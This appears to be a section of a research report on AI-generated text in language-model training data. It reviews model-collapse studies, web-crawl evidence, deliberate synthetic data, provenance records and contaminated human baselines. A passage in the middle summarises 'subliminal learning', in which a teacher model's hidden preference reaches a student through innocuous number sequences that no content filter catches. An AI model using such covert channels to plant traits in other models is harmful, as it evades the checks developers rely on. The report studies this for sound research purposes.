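The damage AI text does determines whether lowering its share is worth losing some human text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and the models gradually come to represent the original data less accurately.

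They demonstrated it with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. The model wrote a continuation of every 64-token passage in the articles, the next model trained on those continuations, and so on. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, rose from 20 to 28 when the later models saw no original text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

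Rare content disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly generates 1,000 new texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, if the next model learns only from those texts, neither it nor its successors will learn about the disease.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that new text on the web usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories and had each model write as many new stories as the original set contained. The models' error in predicting the original kind of story kept growing when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones. With image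 models, adding the new data to the old only slowed the damage, and details such as glasses disappeared from generated faces.

They also proved a result for repeated linear regression, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates the data for the next fit. The table shows the approximate error after ten fits as a multiple of the error after the first.

| What happens to the training data | Error after ten fits |
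|---|---|
| New synthetic data replaces everything earlier | 10 |
| The same, but the synthetic set grows with each round | 2.9 |
| New synthetic data joins everything earlier | 1.5 |

If the data accumulates, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, so its random errors shift the fit a tenth as much as the first batch's and add a hundredth as much squared error. The total squared error, as a multiple of the first batch's, is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that the error almost surely stays bounded in each run, not just on average.

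The proof assumes that the errors in synthetic data are random, and so partly cancel out. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, assume instead that synthetic data differs from real data in a systematic way. For linear regression with plenty of data, they derive

test error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of quantities to learn, σ² the noise in the data, p the synthetic share and c² the average squared gap between synthetic answers and correct ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below p²c². This is the basis for their widely repeated claim that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse.

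The claim is correct under their definition, in which collapse means that more data eventually stops helping. But at a share of 1%, the floor is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone. If σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100, the floor equals the ordinary error when the training set has a million examples. At a share of 10%, the two are equal at 10,000 examples. Because the floor is proportional to the square of the share, the reweighting from 5.5% to 3% would lower it by about 70%, if the AI text in both sources is equally far from human text.

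Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text made the model improve more slowly as the training data grew. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not show this.

In both groups' experiments, the "real" stories were machine-written. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Dohmatob and colleagues used stories written by the open model Mixtral. The experiments therefore measure what happens when training text differs from the test text, whoever wrote it. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, which would include human text of a different kind.

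Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and colleagues think most of the catastrophic predictions result from unrealistic study designs, especially the deletion of earlier data, but they take the loss of rare content seriously.

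Studies still disagree about when synthetic data causes model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats that even a small synthetic share can cause it. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that some studies mixing real and synthetic data found substantial damage from small synthetic shares, while others avoided collapse completely. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data kept and how the training set grows.

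Prevalence estimates can show how realistic a test is. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reduces the real share of the training data from 100% to 15% over six stages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of crawlable pages still contained no AI text in August 2026, so the later stages have a much larger share of AI text than the current web.

Evidence from real web text is scarce. The FineWeb team trained 192 models with 1.8 billion parameters each, two per snapshot, and concluded that the chatbot text in recent snapshots at least did no drastic harm. But newer pages differ from older ones in many other ways, and the snapshots ended in April 2024, when AI text was much rarer than it is now. The team also cautions that the result may not hold for much larger training runs.

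Some loss of variety is already visible. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted websites were on average 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites. They found no significant decline in factual accuracy as AI text spread. On present evidence, a developer who keeps plenty of human text has little reason to fear runaway collapse. Smaller lasting harm is plausible, especially for rare subjects, but these studies did not measure it at the scale of the largest models.

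### Deliberate synthetic data and the choice of source model

Developers also train on AI text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as a standard component of language-model training. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set at the chip company NVIDIA that supplements web pages with rephrased versions of them. A 30% share of AI text in a training set could therefore result from either careful design or neglect. But developers who add synthetic data deliberately know which model wrote it, from what prompt and from which source.

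Knowing the source model can matter even when the text looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the training data contained no mention of them. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It generally required the teacher and student to start from the same underlying model.

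If this happens with web text, a 5% share from a developer's own earlier models could influence a new model's behaviour more than a 5% share from a competitor's. A filter for objectionable content wouldn't catch it. However, the experiments trained students only on the teacher's output, whereas a crawl mixes text from many models and people. The 2026 paper also argues that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The effect may therefore not occur when a developer trains a whole model from scratch.

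Variety among source models may itself reduce collapse, as the title of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether collapse occurs only when a model trains on its own output or also when many different models supply the text. Estimating each model's share of the text would help answer this for the web, but the mixture models fitted to scientific abstracts could barely distinguish similar language models.

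### Provenance records and dated archives

A provenance record documents where a text came from and can supply facts that no statistical estimate can. The *FineWeb Datasheet* gives an example record for a page crawled on 15 October 2021, which proves that the text existed more than a year before ChatGPT's release. A 2025 crawl date proves much less, since the text could be one day or twenty years old. Developers should therefore keep the earliest date on which any crawler saw a page, not just the latest.

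Disclosure rules and watermarks could identify some AI text at its source. Dolezal and colleagues doubt that laws that rely on later detection or easily removed watermarks will be enough. They suggest certifying human text instead, with cryptographic records like those some cameras attach to photographs. Such a record can prove who published a text and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't prove that a person wrote it, because people can sign chatbot output. The records also cover only people who take part. If 5% of new pages carry a truthful human certificate, the AI share of the other 95% still has to be estimated.

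A developer who discards dated copies today may be unable to replace them later. *FinePDFs* reports that when Hugging Face tried to download PDF files again from links in past crawls, the share of dead links in the older crawls was far higher than expected.

### Human reference sets that contain AI text

Nearly every method in use also takes its human baseline from these archives. *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) uses human texts only up to the day of ChatGPT's release, and *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) only up to the end of 2021.

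Estimates by date help with choosing the cutoff. Visokay and colleagues also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. But *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found machine-generated text, such as machine translations, in C4, a training set built from a 2019 crawl. A detector trained on chatbot output may not recognise such text.

An early cutoff is safer but leaves the analyst with an increasingly outdated baseline. The obvious remedy is to add recent text, but a growing part of that is machine-written. Suppose that a supposedly human reference set has an AI share of c. An analyst who uses it as the baseline, with a correct machine rate, will get

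estimate = (β − c) / (1 − c)

where β is the true share. If the collection is 40% AI text and the reference set 20%, the estimate is 25%. A detector's false-positive rate leads to the same error, because the analyst counts correct flags in the reference set as false alarms.

If the reference set has the same AI share as the collection, the estimate is zero. For example, if AI wrote 40% of both last year's crawl and this year's, a developer who used last year's as the human baseline would estimate that this year's contained no AI text.

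An analyst can solve the formula for β only if c is known, and c is itself the prevalence of AI text in a recent collection. Estimating c requires an older reference set, which in turn requires a still older one, and so on back to text from before 2022, with each step adding error.

Cleaning the reference set with a detector doesn't solve the problem either, because this removes the AI text the detector can identify and leaves the AI text it scores as most human. A new detector trained on what remains will learn to classify that kind of text as human, and its measured false-positive rate will look very low because nobody has labelled those texts as AI. Only new text written under supervision, as in the labelling pools, can solve this.
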